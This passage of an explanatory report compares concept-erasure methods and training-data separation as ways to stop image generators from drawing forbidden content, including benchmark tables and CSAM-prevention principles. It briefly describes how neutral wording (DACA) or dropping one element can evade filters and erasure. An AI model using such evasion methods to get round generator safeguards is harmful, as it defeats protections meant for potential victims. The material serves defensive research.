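| MACE (fine-tuning) | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 28.1 | 0.5 |
| TRCE (fine-tuning) | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 15.7 | 5.9 |

Across the four categories of the general task, the average risk ratio fell from 83% to 47% with guidance, 49% with editing and 21% with fine-tuning. Guidance removed most of the violence but little of the explicit pornography. TRCE almost eliminated explicit pornography, but 40% of the prompts for theft and drug crimes still worked. Zhang and colleagues explain that pornographic pictures look more alike than other risky pictures do.

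The researchers also measured how each method affected harmless pictures, using 3,000 ordinary prompts. FID measures how much the altered generator's pictures differ, as a set, from the original generator's, so lower is better. The second figure in each cell is the CLIP similarity between the pictures and their prompts, multiplied by 100, on which the original generator scored 31.0.

| Method | General task | Cartoon characters | Politicians |
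|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 15.8 / 29.8 | 14.5 / 30.1 | 14.4 / 30.0 |
| SLD | 14.9 / 30.0 | 13.1 / 30.3 | 14.7 / 30.1 |
| Safree | 17.6 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 30.2 | 15.5 / 30.2 |
| UCE | 16.6 / 29.7 | 50.2 / 27.4 | 29.6 / 28.5 |
| RECE | 23.1 / 28.4 | – | – |
| SPEED | 21.8 / 29.8 | 18.1 / 30.5 | 11.2 / 31.0 |
| SafetyDPO | 15.8 / 30.0 | – | – |
| MACE | 36.5 / 25.1 | 41.9 / 23.9 | 31.1 / 25.7 |
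| TRCE | 12.1 / 30.5 | 22.5 / 30.4 | 11.1 / 30.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger protection usually lowers image quality. MACE fits this pattern well. It had the lowest risk ratio in four of the six columns, but its pictures matched ordinary prompts far less closely than the original generator's. TRCE is an exception, because on the general task it gave the second-best protection on average and changed harmless pictures less than any other method.

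TRCE may have had an advantage, though. For the general task, Zhang and colleagues used a finished model from TRCE's developers and took the 3,000 ordinary prompts from TRCE's evaluation. Judging by the author lists, four members of the benchmark team had also worked on TRCE.

The results for cartoon characters suggest that some methods remove more than the words on their lists. The researchers supplied 50 keywords for this task, but the benchmark covers 203 characters. At most five prompts were written for each character, and more than 800 prompts remained after checking. If each keyword named one character, the list covered at most 250 prompts, or less than a third of the total. If the other characters had been unaffected, the risk ratio would have stayed at about 57% or higher. TRCE's was 15.7%, so it probably also weakened unlisted characters.

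### Nothing to erase in Anna's prompt

If the service with the party ban erased "surprise party" from its generator, a user who asked for one by name might get an ordinary dinner. But Anna's prompt mentions only the five harmless elements, all of which the generator could still draw.

*VisualErase* (2026) explains that many erasure methods redirect the generator when the text relates to the erased concept. Neutral wording is therefore unlikely to trigger these methods, just as it is unlikely to trigger a prompt filter. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) similarly criticises methods that define a concept by text alone, because text and pictures don't correspond exactly.

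Some methods also find and erase other encodings of the concept. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes RECE, which starts with a UCE edit, calculates a new encoding for each concept from the edited model, erases that too, and repeats. In the benchmark, RECE reduced the risk ratio for explicit pornography to 39.9%, compared with 61.8% for UCE, but it also changed harmless pictures more. Repeated erasure helps when one forbidden thing can be described in many ways, but RECE still needs a concept to start from.

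Erasure is more promising when the forbidden thing has a distinctive appearance. If a generator can't draw nudity, neutral wording won't restore the ability. A surprise party has no such distinctive part. TwoHamsters found no image region corresponding to the harmful relation in FLUX.1, so there may be no single component to remove.

The benchmark doesn't show how much erasure would help against DACA, because Zhang and colleagues tested the altered generators on the original prompts and ran DACA only against filters.

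A developer could instead try erasing the individual elements. *ACE* (2025) describes a method that can erase about 20 concepts together. If the developer bans cats and dogs, a request for "a cat and a dog" should produce neither animal, while a request for a cat and a bird should still produce the bird. This approach bans each element even when it appears alone, but the party ban should apply only to the combination, because a cake is acceptable without the rest of the scene.

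At the earlier rates, each element appears in 60% of surprise party prompts and 20% of harmless ones. The table uses these rates to estimate the damage by showing how many prompts contain something the developer has erased.

| What the developer erases | Surprise party prompts affected | Harmless prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Each element | 99% | 67% |
| Every pair of elements | 91% | 26% |
| Every set of three | 68% | 6% |
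| Every set of four | 34% | 0.7% |
| Only all five together | 8% | 0.03% |

Erasing each element would spoil two thirds of the harmless pictures. Erasing only the full combination would spoil almost none, but a user could get around this by leaving out the cake.

### Erasing the combination but keeping its parts

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, propose CoGFD, a two-stage method for removing forbidden combinations from the generator. They point out that many different combinations can express the same theme, and that removing one can easily damage the generator's pictures of the individual concepts.

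In the first stage, a language model builds a graph of concepts and the logical relations between them. The graph shows which combinations share a theme. For the party ban, it might connect one combination, friends behind a sofa and a woman at the door, with another, colleagues in a dark office and a man stepping out of a lift.

In the second stage, fine-tuning separates the visual features that occur together in these combinations. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes the training as gradient ascent on the combination and gradient descent on the related parts, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference. A simplified version of the objective is

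L(θ) = −D(m) + λ[D(c₁) + … + D(cₙ)]

Here m is the combination and c₁ to cₙ are its parts. D measures how much the altered model's noise estimate for a description differs from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the weight given to the parts. Training minimises L, which pushes the model away from its old picture of the surprise party while keeping its pictures of sofas, doors and cakes close to the originals. In this simplified form, the first term rewards any departure from the old picture, so the result could be a harmless dinner or a blur.

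According to the abstract, CoGFD outperformed the best existing methods in a variety of scenarios while limiting the damage to individual concepts. This is good evidence that a developer can weaken a combination without erasing its parts. But CoGFD's advantage is less impressive because Nie and colleagues compared it mainly with methods for erasing single concepts, which have no good way to target concepts only when they appear together.

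A ban like Anna's remains difficult because CoGFD's graph is a list, even if a language model writes it. Like a filter, CoGFD has to generalise to combinations missing from that list.

The other difficulty is that erasing a forbidden combination may also erase permitted arrangements of the same elements. A generator that can still draw sofas and cakes may be unable to draw the search for the lost earring. A test of combination erasure therefore needs pictures of the elements in permitted arrangements, as well as pictures of each element alone. It also needs neutral descriptions of the forbidden scene, because a model might stop drawing the combination when a prompt uses its usual name but still draw it from DACA's wording.

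*GrOCE* (2025) also uses a graph, though for a different purpose, and its examples include actions and abstract concepts. It tests the erasure of "monster" on prompts about a mummy, a zombie and a hydra, none of which contains that word. This could help with synonyms and members of a category, but the target is still one concept.

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses "compositional" in another sense. Its method removes one object from a prompt that mentions several. If "car" is erased and the prompt is for a yellow car and a green tree, the generator should still draw the green tree. The method needs no retraining, but erasing "cake" would remove the cake from every picture, not only from pictures of surprise parties.

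Erasure can also appear to work because the generator has become worse at composing scenes. Paper Notes' *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) summarises a study of 16 erasure methods, in which aggressive methods severely damaged the generator's ability to count, place objects correctly and give each object the right attributes. Such a model might fail to draw Anna's party because it put the friends in front of the sofa, and it would fail at many harmless scenes for the same reason. FID and CLIP similarity could understate this damage, since a picture with the right objects in the wrong places may still score fairly well.

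### Keeping categories apart in the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a forbidden combination before training the generator. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), published with the organisation All Tech Is Human, recommends ways to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. One of its principles is to separate the categories in the training data that a generator must never combine. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies in the initiative. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* applies this separation to the company's training datasets for image, video and audio models.

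Removing forbidden pictures from the training data is not enough. CameraForensics' *How ‘Safety by Design’ principles aim to change the AI industry* (2024) points out that a model can combine concepts it learned separately, even if no training picture showed them together. This ability also makes image generators useful, since people often ask for scenes that nobody has photographed. Each model's training data therefore has to leave out one of the categories in a forbidden combination altogether.

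There is little direct evidence that this stops a generator from producing the combination. The best indirect evidence in the benchmark comes from PixArt, an open generator. It produced explicit pornography for 20.8% of the relevant prompts, compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but drew weapons, blood and theft better than that model did. Zhang and colleagues infer from the pictures that PixArt's developers built in some form of suppression, but they did not examine its training data. PixArt also still produced borderline pornography for 59.5% of the prompts in that category.

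A three-month progress report from Thorn compares what companies promised with what they say they have done. It provides self-reported evidence of adoption but doesn't measure what the resulting models can draw. Researchers could test that directly by training two otherwise identical generators, one on separated data and one on mixed data, and comparing how often each produces the combination. They could use harmless categories for the test.

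The test would also have to include neutral descriptions. If a developer left out every picture labelled as people hiding, the generator might still combine what it learned from pictures of people crouching and pictures of sofas to show Anna's friends hiding. Separation should work best for a category that the model cannot rebuild from other things it has learned.

### Models that are already public

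All these changes restrict users only if they have to use the altered generator. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everyone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, people can keep using the copies they have. Guidance is even weaker protection for published models, because it is part of the software around the model, and whoever runs that software controls it. People with a copy can also train it further, which may restore what the developer removed.

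Separating the training data also leaves models that developers have already trained and released unchanged. CameraForensics mentions a popular training dataset that turned out to contain thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Cleaning such a dataset protects only models trained on it afterwards.

Civitai, a platform that hosts other people's models, told Thorn that it had no training data to clean because it doesn't develop its own models. A platform like this can refuse to host a dangerous model, which makes the model harder to find, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.
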